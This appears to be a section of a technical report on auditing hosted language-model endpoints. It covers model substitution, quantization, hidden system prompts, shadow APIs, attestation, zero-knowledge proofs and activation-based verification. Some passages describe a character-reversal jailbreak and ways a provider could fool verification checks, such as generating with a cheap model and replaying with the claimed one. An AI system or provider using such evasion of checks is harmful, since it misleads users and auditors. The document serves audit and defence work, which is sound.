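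## Check inference providers and resellers

Dozens of companies may sell access to the same model. In late 2025, 23 of the 29 providers listed by AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts, offered DeepSeek-V3.1. This count comes from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), by Li, He and colleagues, who work for the company behind AI Ping. They also found that listed prices tended to stay close to the developer's, while speed, error messages and maximum input length varied more.

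When one of these endpoints performs worse than the developer's own, the three main explanations are that the provider set up the right model incorrectly, quantized it, or replaced it with another. Any of these can lower a benchmark score and make the endpoint fail an MMD test, so the auditor needs evidence that distinguishes them.

### How Moonshot checks other companies' copies of Kimi

Moonshot AI develops the open-weight Kimi models, which it and many other companies sell access to. After users complained that Kimi K2 handled tools badly on some of those services, Moonshot released a test. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes the test, which sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider and to Moonshot's own API. Each request contains a conversation and a list of tools the model may call, such as web search. Half of the requests are public, and EvalScope's *k2 verifier* lets anyone replay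 them in a general testing package.

The verifier measures whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. Precision, P, is the share of the provider's tool calls that the official API also made. Recall, R, is the share of the official calls that the provider also made. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, a copy of K2 running on vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, called a tool on 1,325 requests. The official API called one on 1,274, and both did on about 1,086. Precision is therefore 82.0%, recall is 85.2% and F1 is 83.6%.

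When Moonshot reran the test on its own API, the average F1 was only 84% for the September version of K2 and 76% for K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Moonshot accepts providers that score above 80% and 73% respectively, but gives no false-alarm rate for these thresholds.

The verifier also measures schema accuracy, the share of tool calls whose contents fit the format the tool requires. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025.

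| Model | Provider or software | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2, September version | Moonshot | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| | Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| | Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| | SGLang (open-source engine) | At least 80% | 1,269 | 73% |
| | Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| | Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Reference | 1,958 | 100% |
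| | Fireworks | At least 73% | 1,703 | 100% |
| | Chutes | 68% | 3,657 | 83% |

The model served by Nebius called tools about half as often as Moonshot's, while the one served by Chutes called a tool on 91% of requests. Groq's tool calls were all formatted correctly, but its model often differed from Moonshot's in when it called a tool, so checking the format alone would have missed the difference.

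Together's schema accuracy was low, but almost the same as the open-source engine SGLang's. Three other hosts also scored between 72% and 73%. Those hosts were probably missing a feature of Moonshot's own service, rather than running different weights.

### Three bugs and a missing safeguard

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly the right weights can perform on the wrong setup. When an engineer first ran K2 on vLLM, the verifier counted 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API. He traced the failures to three bugs.

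The most damaging problem was in the chat template, the rules for turning a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The template also mishandled empty messages and inserted stray code into the prompt. Finally, vLLM's parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's output, discarded valid calls if their identifiers had a slightly unusual format.

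After Moonshot corrected the template and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, valid calls rose to 1,007, but another 318 still failed the format check. In some of these, the model had called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model's tool calls to the tools listed in the request. The API also rewrites old tool-call identifiers before the model sees them. A host that runs the published weights correctly but lacks these additions can therefore score lower than Moonshot.

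The official API can also have faults. In the forum thread *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a user reported that Moonshot's API misread tool definitions, and Moonshot fixed the problem. An auditor who used that API as the reference before the fix might have blamed a host that read the definitions correctly.

Moonshot has since released a broader test with Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about low benchmark scores came from wrong decoding settings, so the new test begins by checking that an endpoint enforces the required temperature and top-p. It then runs two image benchmarks, the tool-calling test, a programming benchmark and AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. Long answers to AIME problems can expose memory faults and quantization damage that don't show up in short ones. The full test takes about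 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release, and it plans a public leaderboard of their results. These measures should help with honest mistakes but are less useful against deliberate substitution, because a host could recognise the public requests.

A tool-calling test may also miss a host that silently cuts off long inputs. To check for this, an auditor can place an invented fact at the start of a long document, ask about it at the end, and repeat the test at several lengths. If the developer's endpoint returns the correct answer at every length but the host's endpoint fails to above 32,000 tokens, the host is probably cutting off long inputs.

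### What a precision label tells the buyer

OpenRouter labels some endpoints with their precision, such as FP4 (a 4-bit format), and lets customers choose one provider for all their requests, so an auditor can avoid endpoints labelled with an unwanted precision. But the label is the provider's claim rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show how the provider rounded the weights.

The developer, rather than the provider, may have chosen 4-bit precision for a model, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* page describes 4-bit weights as the model's native format. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot also trained the newer Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits.

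*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a 2026 test by the newsletter collectgarbage, covers both situations. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, and other companies reduced it to 4 bits after training. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash to run at 4 bits. For each model, the test compared the developer's endpoint, labelled 8-bit, with two 4-bit endpoints from other hosts.

The researchers registered their definitions and main hypothesis before collecting the data. They chose 30 difficult mathematics problems that the developer's endpoint had solved once, and sent each problem to every endpoint three times. They also recorded runaways, meaning answers that reached the 65,536-token limit without giving a result.

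| Model and host | Listed price compared with the developer's | Actual cost per solved problem compared with the developer's |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, DeepInfra | 32% lower | 11% higher |
| GLM-5.2, Parasail | Same | 40% higher |
| V4 Flash, DeepInfra | 36% lower | 33% lower |
| V4 Flash, AtlasCloud | Same | 15% higher |

The 4-bit GLM endpoints returned answers about 6% to 7% longer than Z.AI's. One succeeded on 82 of 90 attempts and the other on 85, compared with 88 at Z.AI. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 82 and 88 about 10% of the time.

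Runaways explain most of the extra cost at Parasail. Two of them accounted for 27% of the money spent there, and without them its average cost per request was 1% above Z.AI's. The main hypothesis was that 4-bit endpoints have more runaways, but the test had too few runaways to confirm it. GLM had three at one 4-bit host, two at the other and none at Z.AI. For three against none, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. It would take at least six against none to bring it below 5%.

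The choice of problems also favoured Z.AI. During selection, its endpoint had runaways on four of 45 candidate problems, and the researchers excluded every problem it failed. Z.AI had no runaways in the main test, but this is weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use.

The evidence that the GLM endpoints behave differently is stronger. The MMD test flagged both 4-bit GLM endpoints as different from Z.AI's, but flagged neither V4 Flash endpoint as different from DeepSeek's. DeepInfra was one of the hosts for both models, so quantization is a more likely explanation than a general fault at DeepInfra. The test used fewer than two answers per prompt on average, so V4 Flash's passes are weak evidence that nothing had changed.

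Benchmark scores might not reveal the problem. NVIDIA's page for its 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 reports that scores fell by at most 0.81 points, as collectgarbage notes. But the company Umans tried a 4-bit GLM-5.2 for four days and withdrew it after users complained that its reasoning broke down. Buyers can learn more from the cost of solving a typical task than from the price per token.

The hosts' usage reports for three of the 4-bit endpoints also gave only 57% to 68% of the reasoning tokens in the returned text, although the total used for billing was accurate. An auditor checking whether a model reasons for longer should therefore count the tokens in the text with the model's own tokenizer.

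### Shadow APIs behind published research

Some resellers don't tell customers where their answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define a shadow API as a service that resells a developer's models through its own accounts, hides its supplier and gets around regional restrictions. In the code for papers at two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 of which used a shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the services.

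Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The researchers used LLMmap, the eight-question fingerprinting method, to compare the services' endpoints with the developers' APIs. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.8%) matched a different model from the one sold. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official API did.

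It is tempting to read 45.8% as the share of fake models, but the individual matches don't all suggest a cheap substitute.

| Model sold | Closest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
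| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek V3 | A |

A seller would gain little by secretly replacing GPT-5-mini with the more expensive GPT-5. LLMmap often confuses related models, so some of the last five mismatches may be errors. The six mismatches in the first four rows are more suspicious, because the matched model is much smaller or lacks the reasoning the customer paid for.

Even the fingerprint matches between the GPT-5 endpoints at A and E and GLM-4 9B are doubtful. On AIME 2025, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below OpenAI's, and GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model, is very unlikely to come so close. Their fingerprints were also further from GLM-4's than the fingerprint of OpenAI's endpoint was from the stored GPT-5 fingerprint. More plausibly, both services used a strong model missing from the fingerprint library, or GPT-5 with an added prompt.

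To estimate the error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap flagged 3% of honest tests and missed 5% of substitutions, while the MMD test flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. If those rates held for the shadow APIs, we would expect LLMmap to raise fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints. But the substitutes in this check were models from the library, and real resellers may add system prompts. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, which included such prompts, LLMmap raised far more false alarms.

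### Accuracy can hide a substitute or suggest one wrongly

Service H's GPT-4o-mini endpoint shows why one benchmark is not enough. Its fingerprint matched Qwen2.5 7B, so Zhang and colleagues tested that model separately. Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. An auditor who used only GPQA would probably not notice if a reseller swapped one for the other.

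On AIME 2025, Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. AIME has 30 problems and the scores are averages of three runs, so Qwen got 3 of 90 attempts right and GPT-4o-mini got 13. This difference would help an auditor tell the models apart, although repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's API. Its accuracy on legal questions was 40 to 43 points lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced.

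The drop was almost the same size at all three services, which suggests a common cause. They might share a supplier or a piece of relay software that cuts answers short, or the researchers' requests might not have worked properly with these services. An auditor could check for empty or unfinished answers and compare the number of reasoning tokens. Without these checks, even a 47-point drop is weak evidence that the services ran a different model.

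Safety results changed too. Zhang and colleagues used a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests by reversing their characters, and had another model rate how harmful the answers were. On one set of requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API but about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A safety researcher who tested the model through a shadow API would have underestimated its risk.

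### Answers, tools and bills at 20 relays

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers, which they call relays, that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the developers, and the other ten charged the same or more.

In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten had at least one model whose accuracy differed noticeably from the official API's on questions chosen to expose cheaper models. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 7%, so price may be related to reliability, but this sample doesn't establish it. Six relays were flagged again in the second round.

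Some relays may have added a long hidden system prompt, which could explain their accuracy flags without model substitution. For one question, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens, but two relays each reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. All three listed exactly 4,224 of these as cached from earlier requests. A hidden prompt would produce this pattern, but the relays could also have misreported the counts. All five relays that reported more than 4,000 extra tokens had accuracy flags in both rounds.

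A hidden prompt could lower accuracy without any change to the weights. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 got 6 of 40 questions right when Wu and colleagues told it to refuse questions it could not answer, and 20 right after they removed the instruction. At another relay, Opus refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, and the accuracy gap disappeared when the researchers excluded refusals.

Extra tokens can cost the customer money. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. One of the six was the relay that had reported 4,418 tokens. At its listed prices, the extra input cost about 0.09 cents per request, about 16 times the price of the 36 tokens the customer had sent.

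In the first round, four relays returned 30 tool calls that the requests had forbidden, 24 of them from one relay. The relays returned none in the second round, and the official APIs returned none in either. A tool call does nothing unless the customer's software carries it out, so the software should reject any call the customer has not allowed.

The researchers also looked for malicious additions, such as dangerous commands in installation instructions, and confirmed none in 3,332 answers. Their requests were harmless and the tools never ran, so the test could have missed a relay that attacks only when a request contains a password or comes from a working agent. Another study they cite found malicious edits in tests of agents that had tools and credentials.

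According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the 2026 study GateScope examined ten gateways' response consistency, billing, speed and memory over several turns. Testing memory is useful because a relay may answer single questions well and still drop earlier parts of a conversation.

### Why these are not market-wide rates

Zhang and colleagues flagged 11 of 24 endpoints for fingerprint mismatches, and Wu and colleagues flagged nine of 20 relay companies for accuracy differences. Both figures are close to 45%, but they measure different things, and neither means that 45% of resellers cheat.

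The samples are also small and far from random. The 24 endpoints belong to three services, and the number of mismatches ranged from two of eight at E to five of eight at A. Zhang and colleagues found the services in academic code, and four of the 17 they identified have since closed. Wu and colleagues found relays through recommendations and web searches, and tested them from the United States. They included only relays with an English-language site, ordinary payment methods and a deposit of no more than $15. Their results may not apply to resellers that serve mainly Chinese customers or accept only cryptocurrency.

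A fault rate from shadow APIs is a poor guide to how often large hosts of open-weight models substitute models, because those hosts serve a different market. Their customers usually know which company runs the model, and developers such as Moonshot can test the hosts openly.

### Rule out faults before alleging substitution

An auditor who finds a difference should start with the causes that take the least work to check and that an honest provider could most easily introduce by mistake.

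| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Template or hidden prompt | Compare input-token counts for identical requests | The endpoint reports more or fewer tokens than the reference |
| Settings or token limit | Match the settings and record why each answer ended | The gap closes, or many answers stop at the limit |
| Tool-call parser | Inspect the raw text where the provider returns it | The text contains a valid call that the API did not pass on |
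| Safety filter | Score refusals separately | The gap disappears without them |
| Truncated input | Ask about a fact at the start of a long document | Failures begin above a certain length |
| Quantization | Compare with local copies at the original and advertised precision | The answers match only the lower-precision copy |
| Another model | Use two different fingerprint methods, then compare with the suspected substitute | The answers match the substitute and no honest configuration of the claimed model |

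Suppose a host's copy of the invented model Heron gets 330 of 500 exam questions right instead of 400. The auditor notices that 80 answers stop at exactly 4,096 tokens. With a higher limit, the score rises to 392, and chance could explain the remaining gap. If the auditor had relied on the first score alone, they might have wrongly accused the host of replacing the model.

An auditor can't run the precision check on a closed model and may not be able to tell a hidden prompt from a substituted model. In that case, a fair report would describe the difference in behavior and ask the reseller to explain it, without attributing it to another model.

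Researchers who run evaluations through another company's host also need to check that the host is serving the model the developer evaluated. A gateway may send requests to several providers, so a single score can mix their answers. The evaluator should choose one provider, turn off automatic fallbacks and, if the developer offers a verifier, run it before the evaluation. Repeating a sample of the tasks on the official API the same day would show whether the host's results can substitute for the developer's.

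Zhang and colleagues recommend that papers give the endpoint's full address, the claimed model version and the date of access, and that researchers repeat a few identity checks throughout the study. Reporting the advertised precision also helps. If the host fails the checks and the official API is unavailable, the evaluator can still publish the results, but should attribute them to that host's endpoint rather than to the model it claims to serve.

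## Ask the provider for proof

A cooperative provider can link a closed model's answers to the weights behind its published results, which outside tests can't do. The provider can commit publicly to the evaluated weights and then supply evidence that those weights produced a particular answer.

### Commit to the weights

The identity record for Heron, the invented model, includes a SHA-256 hash of its weight files. Publishing that hash with the test results commits the developer to those weights. Nobody knows a practical way to find different files with the same hash, so the developer can't later present other weights as the evaluated ones.

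A hash alone is no evidence of what the endpoint runs. Heron's developer could publish Heron's true hash, and even print it next to every answer, while using the cheaper Egret to answer every request.

Any change to the files changes the hash, so a developer that serves several builds of a model has to publish a hash for each and show how it made the builds from the evaluated weights.

Evidence about a particular answer is only useful if the provider can't produce it afterwards with a different model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers a provider that serves users a cheap model but uses the right one whenever a verifier asks for evidence. To prevent this, the provider must commit to a record of its computation before it knows what the verifier will ask. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider commit, with each answer, to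 the scores from which the model chose its tokens, and later prove the computation for randomly chosen requests. Storing the scores takes about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models.

### Attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. Its memory is encrypted, and even the owner of the machine can't read or alter what runs there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such hardware to check which model answers a request. In outline, it works like this:

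1. When the environment starts, the hardware computes hashes of the firmware and software it loads. This is called measured boot.
2. The software creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the environment.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the public key. It signs with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
4. The developer checks the report and sends the model's weights in encrypted form. The software decrypts them, computes their hash and stops if it isn't the expected one.
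5. The user's program checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and the measurements against a list of approved software.
6. The program encrypts the user's prompt so that only this environment can read it. The answer comes back with a signed statement containing the hashes of the weights, the prompt and the answer.

The key in step 2 ties the report to the user's session. Without it, a provider could forward a genuine report from one machine and answer from another. The user's program should also send a new random number each time and check that it appears in the signed report, so the provider can't reuse an old one. (Schnabl and colleagues leave this protection out of their simplified protocol but note that a real system needs it.)

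A model that runs on a GPU needs a second report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU each produce a report. The GPU releases its session keys only after both reports pass the check.

The measurements identify the software but do not show that it behaves well. An approved program could still add a hidden system prompt or forward difficult questions to another model, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. Cai and colleagues point out that this requires open-source serving software and a way to check the model's hash. Attestation also means trusting the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware, so attestation gives weaker protection against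 a provider willing to tamper with its own machines.

### From the audit to the answer

Schnabl and colleagues use the same weight hash for the evaluation and the later service. The developer sends its weights to a trusted environment, and the auditor sends a test program and questions. Both encrypt what they send, and neither can see the other's files. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the weights, program and questions.

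When the developer later offers the model to users, another environment downloads that record and loads the weights only if their hash matches the recorded one. Suppose Heron's record links the hash beginning 9c41e07b to 400 correct answers out of 500. A user whose answer comes with the same hash knows, without seeing the weights, that the model that produced it got that score.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time meant using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B generated 1.84 tokens per second, so an answer of 500 tokens would take about four and a half minutes. At $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, it cost 2.2 times as much as the same model on a similar machine without the protection, and almost 50 times as much as a 16-bit copy on a GPU. (The paper's own figure of 21.7 times the GPU price matches the unprotected machine.)

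The protocol also lets a developer audit a quantized copy and serve the original, with a signed record showing that the copy came from the original weights. The record doesn't show that the two behave alike, so after a safety audit the developer should serve the build that the auditor tested.

### What protected GPUs cost

Running a model on a protected GPU adds much less overhead than the prototype suggests, but estimates vary. Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100, where protection cut throughput by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported larger losses of 17.7% for Mistral 7B and 21.1% for a Qwen model with 30 billion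 weights.

Software probably explains part of the spread. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid found a performance loss of 1% to 3% with a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. Calculations on the GPU were hardly any slower, but encryption added about 12 microseconds to each instruction sent to it. In a simulated model that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the instructions into one, the step took only 4% longer. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but other tests, including those of the H200 in *EnclaveX* (2026), also found that the slowdown shrinks when a server handles more work at once.

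Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a large AI service that handles requests too demanding for Apple's devices, already works on these principles. It lets outsiders inspect the software it runs, though its main purpose is to protect users' data, not to link a model to its test results. Google Cloud rents out protected machines with GPUs, so smaller companies can build attested services without buying the hardware.

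### Prove a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in hardware with mathematics. It lets a developer prove a statement about secret weights W without revealing them:

$$H(W)=h\quad\text{and}\quad f(x,W)=y$$

Here h is the published hash, x is the input, f is the model's computation and y is its output. The verifier sees h, x, y and the proof, but not W.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to benchmark scores. The software converts the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that all hold only if the output is correct. The developer then runs the benchmark as usual and produces a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they all contain the same hash of the model's weights, and compute the score. If the developer wants to keep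 the answers private, a further proof can confirm the score without revealing them.

Users can later challenge an answer they received. The provider fails the challenge unless it proves that weights with the same hash can produce that answer. Because proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest that providers "predict, then prove", which means sending the answer at once and the proof later. Challenging only a random sample of answers also saves work. If a provider substitutes another model on 10% of requests and can't prove any of those answers, 29 random challenges have a 95% chance of exposing it.

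A proven score can still mislead if the model saw the questions during training, because the proof shows only that the committed weights gave those answers.

In 2024 the method was practical only for tiny models. One proof for a language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds and required a key file of 219 GB, although checking it took less than three seconds. Each token a language model generates also needs its own proof. Even if every answer in Heron's exam were a single token, proving 500 of them one after another at that speed would take 16 days. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that ezkl, the software South and colleagues used, ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine for models that represent each token with more than 512 numbers (Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096).

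### The current cost of a proof

Proofs have become much faster since 2024, when a system called zkLLM needed about 13 minutes to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a computation of 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. Sable's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, so a provider could produce them for a sample of requests but hardly for all of them.

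Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. The system therefore suits open-weight models, or audits where the developer is willing to show the auditor the weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens is also large, at 135 MiB, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

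To avoid rounding differences, Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number calculations. Every honest run then gives identical results, but the change slightly alters the model. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the 16-bit original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test, but Solberg did not report refusal rates. A developer that wants to use such proofs should therefore evaluate the whole-number version and publish the results.

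Anthropic has built FlashProve, a proof system that hides the weights. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with it, FlashProve can handle a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. One H100 processes a block of 1,024 tokens in roughly nine seconds, or about 111 tokens per second. By default, each proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the block. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and its proofs don't distinguish an answer the provider cut short from a complete one. Sable checks both the sampling and where the answer stops.

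### Let someone recompute a sample

If the verifier has the weights, the provider can give evidence that takes much less computation. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through their own copy of the model and compares its activations, the numbers it computes internally, with a record the provider saved. Checking takes less time than generating because the copy can process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

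*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. An ordinary hash of the activations would not work, since the slightest rounding difference would change it. To save space, the software stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, just as one can store a line instead of two points on it. The record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for all the last layer's activations over 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B.

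The verifier then compares the rough size of each recorded value with that of the matching value they computed. In honest runs on different processors and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size. When Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and when they changed the model, at least 125 did. With a limit of 38, plus two limits on smaller differences, the method made no mistakes in these tests. However, they chose the limits after seeing results from the same tests, so the method's error rates in practice are probably not zero. They also found only a small gap between 16-bit and 8-bit computation, and did not test slightly retrained models.

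Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive method called Activation-DiFR. It condenses all the activations at a position into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix P that the provider and the verifier share. If a is the provider's list of activations and â is the verifier's, the distance between them is

$$d=\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert$$

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so similar activations stay close together. The table compares this method with the same researchers' shared-seed method, which calculates the tokens an endpoint should have chosen. The scores measure how well each method separated honest runs of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model from altered versions while keeping the false-alarm rate below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

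| Method | Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit memory of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared seed | 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Activation-DiFR | 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| | 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the limit on false alarms, Activation-DiFR scored about 0.85 at detecting a changed random seed, even though the seed can't affect the activations for a given text. This is probably because the honest runs used several types of processor and the altered runs used only one, so the method was partly detecting the hardware.

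A provider can fool methods that check activations by having a cheap model write the answer and the claimed model read it once to produce valid activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost the provider as much as it saved. But they note that a model typically reads text three to five times as fast as it writes it, so the trick could still save money if the cheap model cost very little to run. The shared-seed method catches the trick because the cheap model would often choose different tokens than the claimed model would. This works only if the provider doesn't choose the seed, since it could otherwise keep trying seeds until one fit the answer.

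Karvonen and colleagues also tested five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B by replaying their answers at temperature 0. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and Silicon Flow's were close to an 8-bit copy, as the companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by serving the right model only at temperature 0.

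Spot checks can also make cheating unprofitable. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how TOPLOC checked text generated on computers that the project did not control, during the training of a reasoning model. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid batches and paid penalties for invalid ones. They did not know which batches the project would check. If cheating saves s per batch, the probability of a check is c, and a failed check costs L, cheating doesn't pay as long as

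$$cL>s$$

provided that checks always catch it. If a provider saves $1 per batch and the verifier checks one in 20, the penalty has to be more than $20.

### An auditor inside the company

Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can use these recomputation methods on a closed model. An auditor with that access can combine them with the outside tests, and doesn't need special hardware or proofs that take a lot of computation.

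The auditor should test the model before asking the company for proof. Suppose they send Heron 300 requests from ordinary accounts over two weeks and save the answers and request numbers. They then ask the company for the logs of those requests. The company can't prepare a special server for the test because it has already answered the requests.

With inside access, the auditor hashes the evaluated weights, checks the result against the published hash, and loads the weights onto a machine the auditor controls. For each request, the provider's logs should show the system prompt, precision, settings, seed, filter decisions and the model that answered. The auditor then replays each request under the logged conditions and compares the answers. If all the answers match for 300 requests, and a substituted answer would always fail the check, the auditor can be 95% confident that substitution affects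 fewer than about 1% of such requests.

Replaying each request also helps distinguish a change in the weights from a change in the configuration, such as a lower reasoning effort. If the answers don't match Heron's weights under any of the logged settings, the auditor should look for another model or for an intervention missing from the logs. The auditor can also read the routing and filtering rules, which would have been the easiest way to find a safeguard like Fable 5's hidden one.

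The company still controls most of the evidence. It could recognise the auditor's accounts or alter its logs, so the auditor should choose which accounts and servers to inspect, and ask for the logs without notice. The requests the auditor sends may also differ from those of large customers, so the company could let the auditor's software check a random sample of real requests and release only the scores. That way, nobody has to read private conversations.

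Outsiders then have to trust the auditor. The auditor can make this easier by publishing the weight hash, the number of requests, the error rates and a list of what the company refused to show. The company can refuse the audit entirely unless the law gives the auditor a right of access.

### What each kind of proof covers

Filters and routing are the hardest parts to cover. A proof that Heron's weights produced one answer doesn't rule out that the provider sent the next request to Egret. If a filter blocks a request, it never reaches the weights, so they produce no answer to prove. Attestation can cover these layers only if they run inside the protected environment, but many apps add a system prompt or choose a model before the request reaches it.

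| Method | What it establishes | Whom outsiders must trust | Cost | Precision | System prompt | Filters and routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Which files the developer committed to | The provider | Almost nothing | Only of the stored files | No | No |
| Attestation | Known software and weights produced this answer | The hardware maker and whoever reviewed the software | 1% to 21% of throughput in most tests | Yes | If the measured software sets it | Only inside the protected environment |
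| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights turn this input into this output | The proof method and its software | 41 to 50 times the computation with Sable, which does not hide the weights | Yes | If it is part of the proven input | No |
| Activation records | The claimed weights processed this text | Whoever recomputes it | About 8 bytes per token with TOPLOC, plus one pass through the model | 4-bit copies with Activation-DiFR; 8-bit changes are harder | If the verifier knows the right one | Can expose another model's answers, but not filters |
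| Shared-seed replay | The claimed model would have chosen these tokens | Whoever recomputes them | One pass through the model | 4-bit copies within about 1,000 tokens | If the verifier knows the right one | Can expose another model's answers, but not filters |
| On-site comparison | Logged requests match the evaluated weights and settings | The auditor, and the company's logs | Staff time and a machine that can run the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the logs are complete |

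## Decide when a change invalidates the old results

A difference between the served model and the evaluated one rarely invalidates all of the developer's published results. Which ones remain valid depends on what changed and on what claim each result supports.

A capability ceiling is a claim about the most a model can do, for example that it can complete at most 60% of a set of attack tasks. Refusal behaviour is how often the model declines harmful requests. Resistance to misuse is how hard it is for a determined person to get harmful help despite refusals and filters. The table gives a starting point for each combination.

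| What changed | Capability ceiling | Refusal behaviour | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Fine-tuning of the evaluated weights | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Lower precision | Keep as an approximate upper limit | Retest that build | Retest |
| System prompt | Keep if the evaluators tried strong prompts | Retest | Retest |
| Lower reasoning effort | Keep as an upper limit | Retest | Retest |
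| Higher reasoning effort | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Filter added that only blocks | Keep | Keep for the model; remeasure for the product | Keep |
| Filter removed or loosened | Keep if the evaluators tested without it | Keep only if measured without it | Retest |
| Tools removed | Keep as an upper limit | Retest | Retest |
| Tools added | Retest | Retest | Retest |

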